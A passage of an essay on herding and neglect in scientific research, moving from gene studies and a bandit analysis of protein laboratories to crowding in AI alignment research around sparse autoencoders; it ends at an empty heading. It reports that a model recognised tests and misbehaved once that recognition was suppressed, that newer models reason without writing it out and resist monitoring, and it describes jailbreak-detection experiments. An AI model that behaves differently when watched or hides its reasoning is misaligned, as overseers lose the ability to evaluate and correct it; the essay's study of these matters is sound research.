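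Her result depends more on whether students inherit success, and the evidence on that is incomplete. *The independence paradox in scientific careers* (2024) reports that students earn the most citations when they work at a moderate distance from their mentor's topics, so even safe success may take more than repeating a mentor's work. A Northwestern University study covered by Chemistry World suggests that successful mentors pass on some hidden know-how. Roberta Sinatra, who worked on the study of group size, objected that the Northwestern study left out students who never published or who quit early. Researchers would have to count those students too to estimate t for risky laboratories.

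## Do working scientists neglect long shots?

Studies of published research regularly find that scientists concentrate on a few topics and leave many others almost untouched. This concentration is easy to measure, but it is herding only if more work on the neglected topics would have been worthwhile. Having 77 per cent of chemists on crystallography was 22 people too many in Kitcher's community of a hundred, but 75 or 80 per cent was exactly right in a community of twenty. Nobody could tell from the percentages alone which community was herding. Finding out would require estimating what the neglected method would have produced, and there is little evidence about that because few people worked on it.

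Some researchers compare the real order of discoveries with a random one. *On the Growth of Scientific Knowledge* does this for yeast biology, where a newly found interaction may link genes that biologists already know or bring in new ones. By 1995, the known network of protein interactions contained 390 genes, compared with about 655 in simulations that shuffled the years of discovery. Biologists clearly preferred familiar genes, but a random order is not the best one, because work on a familiar gene may be cheaper and easier to interpret.

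Published papers also leave out most failed projects. Suppose biologists divide their projects equally between safe questions, which lead to a paper 80 per cent of the time, and long shots, which lead to one 10 per cent of the time. Only one published paper in nine would come from a long shot. A reader of the journals would think that the field avoided risk, although half of its projects were risky.

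### The rewards of conventional and novel research

*Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013) uses 6.5 million abstracts to study how biomedical scientists choose problems. It counts two chemicals as linked once an article has mentioned both. Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8 per cent of the links in new articles repeated known ones, 12.4 per cent were new links between known chemicals, and 1.8 per cent were "jumps", links involving a chemical new to the literature.

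These shares hardly changed over the period, although the number of untried links grew from 22 to 188 times the number of known ones. Foster and colleagues conclude that scientists were not taking full advantage of their opportunities. The growth in untried links is weak evidence for this, because the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of chemicals, and most of those pairs may not be worth studying.

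Their comparison of rewards is more informative. They classified each article by its riskiest link and calculated how often a risky project would have to succeed to earn as many citations, on average, as a conventional one. The last column of the table applies their ratios to a conventional project with an assumed 80 per cent chance of publication.

| Type of project | Average citations if published | Chance of publication needed to break even |
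|---|---|---|
| Repeats known links | 8.38 | 80% |
| Makes a new link between known chemicals | 11.00 | 61% |
| Introduces a new chemical | 12.90 | 52% |

Foster and colleagues think that risky projects fail more often than this, and that a scientist who wants citations should therefore usually choose a conventional one. They could not check the failure rate because their data do not include failed projects.

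Even if the estimated odds are right, they show that science neglects risky research only if citations undervalue that research. If citations measured value accurately, the projects with the highest expected citations would also be the most valuable, and scientists would be right to choose them. Citations plausibly do undervalue risky research, since a failed project can teach the community something without earning any citations, but the study does not measure this.

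Some scientists took more risks than a desire for citations would explain. Foster and colleagues suggest that these scientists were gambling on exceptional recognition. Their evidence is that the winners of 137 scientific prizes introduced new chemicals and some kinds of new link more often than other scientists. But prize winners are those whose gambles succeeded. Without data on scientists who took similar risks and won nothing, we can't tell whether the gamble was good or whether the hope of a prize motivated it.

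Scientists who move to a new field also seem to be at a disadvantage. Musser describes a study by Dashun Wang and colleagues of 26 million papers, in which just over 7 per cent of papers by veterans of a discipline were among the 5 per cent most cited, compared with 2 per cent of papers by newcomers. Wang and his colleagues mostly attribute the gap to the difficulty of working in an unfamiliar field, partly because it is the same for younger and older scientists. If they are right, the gap gives scientists a reason not to explore, but it is not an error in how the community awards credit.

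### Neglected genes

Human genes offer a better test, because there is some independent evidence about which ones matter. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018) combined data from 36 sources on human protein-coding genes. The 16 per cent of these genes that biologists had reported on by 1991 accounted for 49 per cent of the literature in 2015. The number of papers on a gene up to 2010 closely predicted the number in the next five years (correlation 0.84).

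Much of this attention seems to depend on how easy a gene is to study. Stoeger and colleagues could predict the number of papers on a gene fairly well from 15 features, such as its length and how much of its product is present in various tissues (a correlation of 0.61). Biologists have long suspected that these features affect how easily traditional methods can detect and study a gene. The correlation rose to 0.87 when the researchers used a fuller set of features and added the number of papers on related genes in other species.

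Two signs of a gene's importance do not depend on how many papers have been written about it. One is that people rarely carry mutations that disable the gene, which suggests the body needs it. The other is a link to a human trait in a genome-wide association study, which compares the DNA of many people. The most-studied genes were three to five times more likely to show such signs, but they received 13 times as much attention as the least-studied ones. Stoeger and colleagues conclude that researchers put disproportionate effort into genes that are already well studied.

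This is closer to measuring herding than a count of papers is, but it has weaknesses. The comparison sorts genes by attention, so it selects the extremes of attention but not of importance. That would widen the gap even if biologists had allocated their effort sensibly on imperfect information. Attention also shouldn't necessarily be proportional to importance. In Kitcher's model, diminishing returns call for a fairly even division of effort, which would make the real pattern look worse, but methods that need a critical mass can justify much more concentration. An important gene may also be too hard to study with existing tools.

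Funding intended for exploration has not corrected the imbalance. Stoeger and colleagues found the same skew in exploratory NIH grants that do not require preliminary data. About 5 per cent of the genes accounted for half of the resulting publications. Funders may also misjudge how much risk they are taking. Carl Bergstrom told Musser that the European Research Council had boasted in a document that 80 per cent of the projects in a high-risk programme had produced major advances. With that success rate, the projects were probably not very risky.

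Later work looked for the stage at which biologists drop the neglected genes. Modern experiments can test thousands of genes at once, and *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* cites earlier evidence that little-studied genes are often among the hits. The study found that scientists shift their focus towards familiar genes when they summarise and write up their results, and that later research keeps to those genes. The cost of the first experiment cannot explain this, because the scientists had already run it. They may have expected less credit for an unfamiliar gene, or found it harder to say anything useful about one.

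Biologists behaved similarly when they faced a new disease. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* looked at human genes that genome-wide data had linked to COVID-19. Researchers had so far studied only those that had already received more attention than other genes before the pandemic. The study was published too early to establish how much the neglected genes mattered, or whether projects on them were under way.

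Drug developers also return to familiar targets. In *The clinical trials puzzle*, a model reproduces the number of drugs aimed at each protein only if developers favour proteins that others have already tested. Developers test only about 21 new targets a year, and one protein is a target of 175 drugs, 17 per cent of the total. But a developer may reasonably prefer a protein that has already led to a working drug, so the pattern does not show that untested proteins would have done as well.

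Scientists may neglect some possibilities because they do not know about the relevant findings. *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* examined how scientists connect known facts about compounds, genes and diseases. Scientists connected only a small percentage of these facts, and did so faster when the facts were already close together in the citation network. More credit for exploration would do little to help a scientist who does not know one of the facts a discovery depends on.

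### Laboratories that explored

The strongest contrary evidence comes from laboratories that recorded their failures. Zhuo (2022), in *Exploit or Explore?*, studied structural biologists in the Protein Structure Initiative, a US programme that ran from 2000 to 2015 and cost $1.3 billion. The laboratories made 961,260 attempts to find the structures of 335,553 proteins, and 98 per cent of the attempts failed. They tried 71 per cent of the proteins once and fewer than 4 per cent more than ten times. Zhuo treats the work as a bandit problem, in which each protein is an option and laboratories can learn from each attempt about that protein and similar ones.

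In a later version of the study, Zhuo, in *Navigating the Exploitation-Exploration Tradeoff*, compared ten rules that the four largest laboratories might have been following. The best fit was a modified Upper Confidence Bound rule, which gives extra weight to options that have had few trials. Each possible trial receives a score of

expected reward + √(A/n) − d × (time since the protein's last trial)

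where n is 1 for a protein's first trial, 2 for its second, and so on. A and d are numbers that Zhuo estimated from each laboratory's choices. The laboratory runs the trials with the highest scores. The square root is an exploration bonus, and the last term favours proteins that the laboratory has tried recently.

Suppose that A is 36 and that the delays are too short to matter. A protein with an expected reward of 4 has already failed three times, so its score is 4 plus a bonus of 3, or 7. An untried protein with an expected reward of 2 has a bonus of 6 and a score of 8, so the laboratory tries it next. If it fails, its bonus falls to about 4.2 and its score to 6.2 or less, and the laboratory goes back to the first protein. Under this rule, the laboratory therefore tries long shots but does not persist with them for long.

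This rule assigned an average probability of 70 to 91 per cent to the trials that the laboratories ran, depending on the laboratory. A "greedy" rule, which always chooses the highest expected reward, assigned them 53 to 69 per cent. The scientists did not calculate these scores, but they told Zhuo that they tried many proteins once and then returned to the important or promising ones.

Zhuo then simulated what would have happened without exploration. In the 2022 version, the four laboratories would have attempted 82 per cent fewer projects, produced 51 per cent fewer structures and received 57 per cent fewer citations. The later version's results are more mixed. The table shows total rewards from 2005 to 2015, valued according to each laboratory's apparent preferences and scaled so that the best-fitting rule scores 100.

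| Laboratory | Best-fitting rule | No exploration | Try each protein once, then stop exploring |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 100 | 125 | 128 |
| Illinois | 100 | 29 | 57 |
| New Jersey | 100 | 35 | 54 |
| New York | 100 | −3 | 63 |

Exploration was very valuable in three of the laboratories, although Zhuo warns that the New York records are unreliable. The California laboratory would have done better with no exploration than with the rule that best describes its behaviour, so it may have explored too much. Zhuo could not explain the difference with only four laboratories to compare.

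Exploring was also more valuable when a laboratory was worse at predicting success. If the Illinois laboratory had known every protein's true chance of success, it would have earned 271,166 units of reward with the greedy rule and 175,215 with the exploring rule. When Zhuo added large random errors to the laboratory's estimates, the greedy rule's total fell to 106,942, but the exploring rule still earned 166,671.

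The NIH paid for these laboratories through cooperative agreements instead of its usual competitive grants, and assigned or approved the proteins that each could work on. They therefore faced little competition for money or research questions. They also had to record every trial, including failures, in a shared database, so their effort was visible. From 2005 the NIH expected each large laboratory to produce 200 structures a year, and judged the laboratories on novelty and medical importance as well as quantity.

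This arrangement removed several of the pressures that should discourage exploration. A laboratory could not leave its assigned proteins to its rivals, and a failed trial did not threaten anyone's career. The four largest laboratories received about $724 million and ran about 820,000 trials, or less than $900 per trial. Trying a doubtful protein once is a much smaller commitment than spending three years on a method that may not work.

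Every protein in the data received at least one trial, and laboratories that felt obliged to try whatever the NIH assigned could have produced similar records. Even so, the study shows that scientists do not always avoid long shots. It does not contradict the evidence of neglect elsewhere, because most scientists work under very different conditions.

### AI tools and the range of science

AI tools could make scientists more productive while drawing them towards the same topics. Hao, Xu and colleagues tested this with 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024; published in *Nature* in January 2026). They used a language model to search titles and abstracts for signs of AI use and identified 310,957 papers, or 0.75 per cent. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers per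 year as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years sooner.

To measure focus, Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. For each field, they drew 1,000 AI papers at random, found their average position, and measured the distance from there to the farthest paper in the sample, which they call the knowledge extent. They repeated the draw 1,000 times and did the same for papers that did not use AI. The median knowledge extent was 4.63 per cent smaller for AI papers.

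The measure depends on the single most distant paper in each sample, so it is sensitive to outliers. But by another measure, which accounts for the distribution of all the papers, AI papers were also more concentrated. The knowledge extent was smaller for AI papers in more than 70 per cent of over 200 subfields.

Hao and colleagues state in their abstract that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics, but their comparison cannot establish this. They compare papers that used AI with papers that did not, and any group of papers that share a technique will probably resemble one another somewhat. If the AI papers were extra work, science as a whole would cover at least as many topics with them as without them. The range would shrink only if AI drew scientists away from other topics, and the difference in knowledge extent does not show whether that happened. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that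 they cannot fully identify cause and effect.

They did examine why AI use varies between topics. The amount of available data made a large difference, while a topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding priority made almost none. They worry that science will move away from questions about origins, where data are scarce. They also found that papers citing the same AI paper were 22 per cent less likely to cite one another. They interpret this as a sign of overlapping work around popular topics, though it might also happen if scientists from unrelated areas cited the same paper for its software.

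The release of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts protein structures, offers a better test of causation. In July 2021 researchers gained access to hundreds of thousands of predicted structures, many for proteins with no previously determined structure. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found that basic research on these proteins then increased by 15 to 40 per cent relative to proteins that already had a structure. It found no such shift in early drug development. AlphaFold2 led basic researchers to study more of the neglected proteins, apparently because it supplied the structural information that had been missing.

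*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) also reports that research that adopts AI tends to be more novel and to receive more citations, although the benefit depends on how scientists use it. This is compatible with Hao and colleagues' findings, because they measured the range of a whole group of papers. Every paper in a group could combine ideas in a new way while the group stayed within a few topics.

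### When AI agents choose the ideas

AI agents may affect the range of science more directly if they propose the research themselves. The agents in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* produced less varied ideas than human scientists and stayed closer to their starting point. Each agent began with five related papers and instructions to propose something novel. The agents' ideas had an average distance of 0.322 from the starting papers, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of those starting papers. A larger number means a greater difference in subject. Only 10.5 per cent of the agents' ideas contained a new research question, but 90.4 per cent contained a new method.

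This comparison probably exaggerates the difference in distance. A human paper counted as a follow-up if it cited just one of the five papers, even in passing, while the agents had to begin from all five. Four of the five language models were also fairly small, and all of them are now behind the best available. But the fifth and most capable, GPT-5.4, produced the narrowest range of ideas, so a better model does not necessarily solve the problem.

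AI agents can also explore too little within a single project. In the trial runs for *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), they often settled on an approach too early. The researchers then told them to explore for 48 hours before writing a paper, although another agent could waive the rule if it judged the exploration sufficient. The agents still committed to unpromising approaches too quickly. An agent can do this without rivals to follow or credit to win, so the cause may lie in how it searches.

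### Which mechanism could each finding support?

Very few of these studies were designed to separate the effect of credit from other possible causes of neglect. For each main finding, the table lists the mechanism that fits best and another explanation the finding doesn't rule out.

| Finding | Mechanism it could support | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional projects may bring more citations on average (Foster and colleagues) | Career risk | Citations may reflect the true value of the work |
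| Research keeps to genes that biologists discovered early (Stoeger and colleagues) | Copying earlier choices | Those genes are easier to study |
| Scientists leave unfamiliar genes out when they write up results (*Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*) | Lower expected credit | Unfamiliar results are harder to interpret |
| Drug developers reuse known targets (*The clinical trials puzzle*) | Free riding or copying | Known targets are safer |
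| Scientists connect nearby facts sooner (*The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research*) | Limited information | Nearby facts are more closely related |
| AI papers cover a narrower range (Hao and colleagues) | Credit draws people to a crowded method | AI works best where data are plentiful |
| AI agents propose similar ideas (Tang and Yang) | Shared beliefs from similar training | All the agents started from the same papers |

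The evidence about genes suggests that several causes act together. Technical difficulty may have determined which genes biologists studied first, and the resulting tools and knowledge then made those genes more attractive to the next generation. The genes left out of written results are the best place to look for an effect of credit, because researchers already have data on these genes and have decided not to pursue them. A study could ask the researchers why, or test whether referees judge the same result less favourably when it concerns an unfamiliar gene.

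Zhuo's laboratories fit the career-risk explanation, since they explored widely when failure did them little harm. But their funding also reduced competition and made their effort visible, so we can't say which change mattered most.

Free riding has the least direct support. None of these studies found scientists delaying a test because they expected someone else to run it. The drug industry would be a promising place to look, since a company can wait for a rival to show that a new target works and then develop its own drug for it. Companies that free ride should test fewer new targets when they expect to learn more from their rivals' trials, while companies that copy should sometimes choose a popular target even when their own data favour another.

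## Does AI alignment research show crowding?

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. It has no settled method. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that he thought most current systems were pretty well aligned but that he was very worried about future ones.

The field is small, its evidence is often hard to interpret, and many of its ideas may take years to pay off. The models of crowding and free riding suggest that neglect does more harm in these conditions. Alignment researchers also publish lists of who is working on what and often explain publicly why they change direction, so their choices are fairly easy to examine.

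### Papers, people and money

*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* (Arb Research, 2025) is the most detailed record of papers, and sorts a year of papers and blog posts by research agenda. Its *Methodology* page defines an agenda loosely, as work that shares methods, aims or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". The table adds up the outputs listed under 74 agendas for the year to 30 November 2025. It excludes the separate lists for each company, and a paper can count more than once if it belongs to several agendas.

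| Area | Agendas | Outputs | Share of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box safety (shaping or monitoring what models do, mostly without looking inside them) | 25 | 222 | 29% |
| White-box safety, or interpretability (studying what happens inside models) | 14 | 202 | 26% |
| Evaluations (testing what models can and will do) | 12 | 183 | 24% |
| Theory | 9 | 65 | 8% |
| Systems of several AIs or people | 6 | 62 | 8% |
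| Using AI to solve alignment | 5 | 25 | 3% |
| Systems designed to be safe from the start | 3 | 13 | 2% |

Ten of the 74 agendas account for 36 per cent of the outputs. The largest are miscellaneous red-teaming, in which researchers attack models to expose their faults (57 outputs), sparse autoencoders (44), tests of capabilities (34) and reverse engineering (33). The 25 smallest agendas, with five or fewer outputs each, together account for 13 per cent.

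Alignment research looks less concentrated than research on human genes, where the 16 per cent of genes that biologists reported on first accounted for 49 per cent of the literature. The largest 16 per cent of alignment agendas account for 40 per cent. But genes are natural units, whereas Arb Research split and merged agendas as it went along. Treating interpretability as one agenda would make the field look much more concentrated.

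The review also probably makes neglected work look scarcer than it is. Its compilers try to include early-stage ideas but admit that they "mostly capture legible work on legible problems". A commenter from the organisation described in the review's entry on deliberately neglected approaches reported that the entry gave the wrong titles for all three outputs it listed.

The number of papers on a topic is a poor guide to how many people work on it. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on "iterative alignment", which means adjusting models by optimising their outputs, but its review lists only 18 research outputs in that area. The review lists 44 for sparse autoencoders, and its *Sparse Coding* entry estimates that 50 to 100 full-time staff work on them. Teams at AI companies who prepare models for release do most iterative alignment, and presumably much of their work goes into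 products instead of papers.

Counting staff by organisation gives a different result again. Organisations that focus on technical AI safety had roughly 620 full-time staff in 2025, hardly more than the estimate for iterative alignment alone. The figures are close because the count by organisation includes only 85 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined. If each organisation is put in a single category, about a fifth of the staff are counted under interpretability. But a third of those are at Anthropic, which also does a lot of other safety research.

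Funding is harder to trace because the review lists funders but does not collate how much they gave. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is listed as a funder of more than 20 agendas and also paid for the review. Its support might keep the field varied, or most of its money might go to a few of those agendas, but we can't tell which without the amounts. These counts also don't break down the topics that training programmes offer newcomers, although those topics could shape the field for years.

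It is also unclear whether the field is becoming more concentrated. *Methodology* puts the field's growth at around 20 per cent a year. The review had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, but its compilers searched harder each time and changed their categories, so the editions are not comparable.

### How sparse autoencoders work

The second-largest agenda, research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), is a good test case because many researchers joined it quickly and a leading team then publicly cut back. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, and a single number rarely matches one recognisable idea. An SAE rewrites each list as a combination of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary.

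Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, give the usual form. An encoder turns the activations h into feature strengths z, most of which are zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activations as b + Dz, where D holds the dictionary and b is a constant. Training minimises the average of

‖h − b − Dz‖² + λΩ(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the second penalizes using many features, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers hoped the features would correspond to real concepts inside the model, including ones a safety team would want to detect, such as deception.

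Studies in 2023 and 2024 used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find useful features in language models, and other groups soon built larger dictionaries of these features. Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale up SAEs and study their basic science. Robert Wiblin, introducing a 2025 interview with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, said the wider field of interpretability had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years amid "enormous hype".

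A few people played a large part in this growth. Nanda co-authored 12 of the 40-odd papers that the *Sparse Coding* entry lists for 2025. If many newcomers learned the subject from the same few mentors, their judgements about SAEs were not independent.

### A practical test

SAE researchers have no list of a model's true features to check their results against. In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (2025), Lewis Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the DeepMind team therefore tested whether SAEs could beat simpler tools at something useful.

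The task was to detect when a user wanted help with something harmful, even if the prompt included a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get around a model's safeguards. The researchers trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others, from different datasets and with different jailbreaks. One kind, a linear probe, took a weighted sum of all the model's activations. The other used one or a few SAE features. The researchers expected the SAE classifiers to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier with only a few meaningful inputs should be less likely to rely on spurious patterns in the training data.

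The linear probe instead generalised better than the SAE classifiers. On unfamiliar prompts, it ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one about 99.9 per cent of the time. Classifiers with a single SAE feature did worse. Those with five or more features were almost perfect on familiar prompts but lost more accuracy than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones. Retraining the SAEs on chat data narrowed the gap but did not close it.

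SAEs did help the researchers spot accidental differences between their harmful and harmless prompts, such as some prompts ending in brackets. They removed these differences before the main comparison, which probably helped the linear probe, so the test was slightly unfair to SAEs. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could spot such patterns about as well. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they describe being repeatedly "tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they found a strong enough rival method. The two studies are not fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both.

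The DeepMind team decided to give SAEs lower priority and speculated that the interpretability community was "somewhat over invested" in them. Its reasons included other groups' poor results when using SAEs to remove knowledge from models or steer their behaviour, and the growing number of known defects in SAEs. The team still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour and did not suggest that everyone should stop working on them.

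Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thought the test measured the wrong thing, because even an SAE that broke activations down perfectly might not produce a better classifier of this kind. He also pointed out that when a method that involves no interpretation wins, the result counts against interpretability in general as much as against SAEs. He thought interpretability was most valuable where nobody has data that isolates the behaviour of interest, which is not the case for a task with thousands of labelled examples.

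If Marks is right, the results are weak evidence that researchers should have moved from SAEs to other kinds of interpretability. They might instead mean that some researchers should have left interpretability altogether, or that the team had picked a task on which no interpretability method was likely to win.

### Where the researchers went

The main interpretability teams did not all move to the same alternative. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, described a shift from fully reverse-engineering neural networks to solving measurable problems with the simplest tool that works. Its leading example came from Anthropic, whose tests found no misbehaviour in the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the model had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with recognising tests, it misbehaved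 about 8 per cent of the time. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not improve on it.

Meanwhile, researchers at OpenAI were training models to be easier to interpret from the start. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* calls this "a very ambitious bet" and acknowledges that this kind of interpretability has so far been less immediately useful.

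Anthropic kept working on SAEs while developing other methods. In *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) call SAEs a valuable tool and present a new variety. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improve the Jacobian lens, a different technique for reading out the concepts a model represents partway through its processing. Anthropic has also trained its model Claude to translate its own activations into readable text. In December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team was concentrating more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team's main aim had previously been to break models down completely into understandable parts.

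Research on SAEs continued elsewhere, with mixed results. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial data with known features and found that SAEs recovered only 9 per cent of them. Lamsiyah and colleagues reviewed 138 studies and concluded that the usefulness of SAEs depends on the task and on the method they are compared with. In one benchmark for making a model answer in a chosen language, the best SAE method scored 42.3 and a simpler method scored 84.5, although the two intervened at different layers of the model.

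### Too many people, or a fair test?

The disappointing results do not by themselves show herding, since even Strevens's Superintendent would have backed some methods that later failed. In 2023 SAEs had produced striking early results on a problem that everyone in the field wanted to solve. Putting many people on such a method, testing it and moving on when the results disappoint is roughly what a good gambler does in a bandit problem.

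The stronger evidence of waste is how late the practical tests came. The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged its progress by how accurately the SAEs reconstructed activations with few features. Looking back, the team thinks it made "significant tactical errors". It learned little in the first six months about whether SAEs would lead to an interpretable picture of a model's activations, and far more once it tried practical tasks. Nothing in its account suggests that those tasks had to wait, so earlier tests might have freed many researchers for other work sooner.

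Kitcher's model shows what else we would need to know to judge the number of people. With diminishing returns, we can rewrite his formula for the optimum as

n₁ − n₂ = (ln p₁ − ln p₂)/k

n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people on the two methods, p₁ and p₂ are the methods' ceilings, and k is again how quickly they level off. In this example, 75 people work on SAEs, the middle of the estimated range, and 3 work on brain-like AGI safety (the review's estimate is 1 to 5). That agenda studies how the human brain produces social and moral instincts, in the hope of building something similar into AI. The table shows how much more promising SAEs would have to be for this split to be the best one.

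| k | People needed to reach half the ceiling | How many times higher the SAE ceiling must be |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7 | 1,300 |
| 0.05 | 14 | 37 |
| 0.02 | 35 | 4 |

The split is very hard to defend if seven people can do half of what a method will ever achieve. If that takes 35 people, someone who thinks SAEs are four times as promising should be satisfied with the split. These figures are only a rough guide because the two agendas address different parts of the alignment problem, which Kitcher's model doesn't account for.

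Nobody has measured k for either agenda. SAEs are costly to train and need people with several kinds of expertise, which suggests that progress requires a fairly large group. But Lamsiyah and colleagues describe at least seven rival rules for deciding which features an SAE may use at once. One of them, BatchTopK, reconstructs activations better than its predecessor TopK, but has mixed results against another rival when they are compared on how much they worsen a language model's predictions. This run of variations suggests that researchers who joined later may have been adding little.

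### What credit would have to do

The growth of SAE research was credit-driven herding only if too many people joined and they did so because a paper on SAEs brought them more recognition than an equally useful paper on something else. In Kitcher's lottery, credit draws people away from a crowd, so herding would also require something to cancel that effect.

This could have happened in two ways. A success with a fashionable method may earn more credit than an equally valuable success elsewhere. A popular method also has an established audience and free tools, such as the trained SAEs that DeepMind released for its Gemma models. If each newcomer can publish her own variation and find readers for it, she does not have to split the credit for a single result with the others, and a crowd may increase her credit.

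The best evidence of credit-driven crowding would be researchers who thought another method more promising but chose SAEs to get a job or a publication. Researchers' public statements fit sincere optimism at least as well as credit-seeking. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* contains the admission "we really wanted SAEs to win!", and DeepMind's researchers describe a mistake about how to measure progress. These statements don't rule out credit-seeking, because people seldom admit to working for recognition.

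Researchers also received credit for challenging SAEs. A leading machine-learning conference published the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues. A moderator of the forum where DeepMind's negative results appeared chose the post for special attention, partly because the results were negative. The first researchers to show a popular method's weaknesses can become well known for it, and that reward should attract people to neglected tests. But the reward depends on the method already being popular, and a careful negative result about an obscure method would attract much less interest.

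The clearest complaint about credit is that it discourages rigour. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by an OpenAI researcher, describes this problem in research that tries to explain exactly how a model produces a behaviour. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests, so progress means passing slightly stricter tests than before. Nobody wants to write the resulting papers, because they look no more impressive than earlier ones. If this is common, credit causes some under-exploration within ambitious interpretability, but that doesn't show that credit also drew too many people to SAEs.

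### Other reasons to work on the same thing

Shared beliefs explain the SAE case with fewer assumptions. Researchers thought that SAEs might make every other kind of interpretability easier, and those at DeepMind changed course when the evidence changed. People who herd for credit should be slower to leave, because the rewards for working on a fashionable method can outlast the evidence for it. The 44 outputs in the 2025 review are weak evidence of such herding, because many were probably under way before DeepMind announced its decision. Several also report faults in SAEs, such as two SAEs learning different features from the same data.

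Employers' needs probably explain more of the field as a whole. The largest group in the review adjusts models that companies are about to sell. Lindsey likewise attributes Anthropic's change of direction to a growing need to investigate real incidents, including AI systems' exploits against real people and computers, and to fears that models are doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. An employer who assigns people to urgent problems may neglect other problems, but the people assigned are not following a crowd.

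Anyone can send prompts to a commercial model, but SAEs require a model's internal activations, so researchers outside the big companies mostly study open models such as Gemma and Llama. A researcher in the discussion of DeepMind's results pointed out that black-box methods also avoid the large initial cost of training an SAE. Limited access can therefore concentrate outside researchers on cheap black-box work, or on whichever interpretability method already has free tools. A shortage of funders would have a similar effect if researchers chose agendas to suit one foundation's tastes. The funding lists show that this is possible but don't establish that it happens.

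Concentration looks more sensible to researchers who expect very powerful AI within a few years, because they have less reason to start a twenty-year project, however promising. Google DeepMind's team wants its work to produce results within about ten years and particularly values results within two to five. A belief in short timelines could lead researchers to abandon a whole class of slow methods at once, even if credit were perfectly fair. If that belief were wrong, everyone would share the error, and in Kitcher's model competition for credit makes shared errors more harmful.

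Ease of measurement may have the widest influence, because it affects employers, funders and researchers alike. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that judging interpretability by whether it beats black-box methods selects for work that does so, whether or not it brings understanding. DeepMind's experience shows that having no practical test is dangerous too. Its team spent a year improving reconstruction error, which was measurable but a poor guide to the goal, and learned little about what it wanted to know.

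Automated research could strengthen this pull. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten problems, including deception and sycophancy, that public benchmarks already measure. The agents' best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly because success on them is measurable, unlike success at supervising systems whose work people cannot easily judge. AI agents will therefore be easiest to use on problems that already have good measures. This might crowd those problems further, or it might free human researchers to work on others.

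### The case for neglected agendas

A good argument for more work on long shots is that existing methods could fail for the same reason. Many of the 25 black-box safety agendas in the review, which have 222 outputs between them, depend on reading what models say and write, so they are less varied than their number suggests. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. If that trend continues, several of these methods could fail together, so a method that fails for different reasons can be worth supporting even if it is unlikely to succeed.

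*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* makes a related case for trying to understand neural networks completely. Future systems will probably differ greatly from current ones, and knowing why a safety method works makes it easier to predict when it will stop working. The essay also claims real progress. A well-known 2022 explanation of one simple behaviour involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. A newer method explains behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but in models specially trained to be interpretable.

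One respondent to the essay doubts that people could ever completely understand a powerful AI, because it would contain more detail than any person could hold in mind. The respondent still wants the field to pursue most of these projects, so the disagreement is mainly about how many people should work on them.

### The case for concentration

Defenders of concentration can point out that the field is too small to cover everything. Spreading 620 people evenly over 74 agendas would leave about eight on each, which may be too few for a method that needs many researchers. An agenda with almost nobody on it may also be a bad idea that competent people have considered and rejected.

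Google DeepMind's team adds that research with regular feedback makes faster progress for the same effort, and that basic science without milestones "feels like fumbling in the dark". It claims that one more researcher would achieve more on practical problems than on ambitious interpretability, though it does not want the latter to stop. This comparison is the right one because it concerns marginal gains.

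However, the answer can change as people follow the advice. The review lists only 3 outputs for pragmatic interpretability in 2025, compared with 33 for reverse engineering, so DeepMind was recommending an uncrowded method. A year later, Anthropic's team had moved in the same direction. The next researcher to join them may add less than she would have in 2025, and she may be more useful working toward complete understanding.

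### How far the evidence goes

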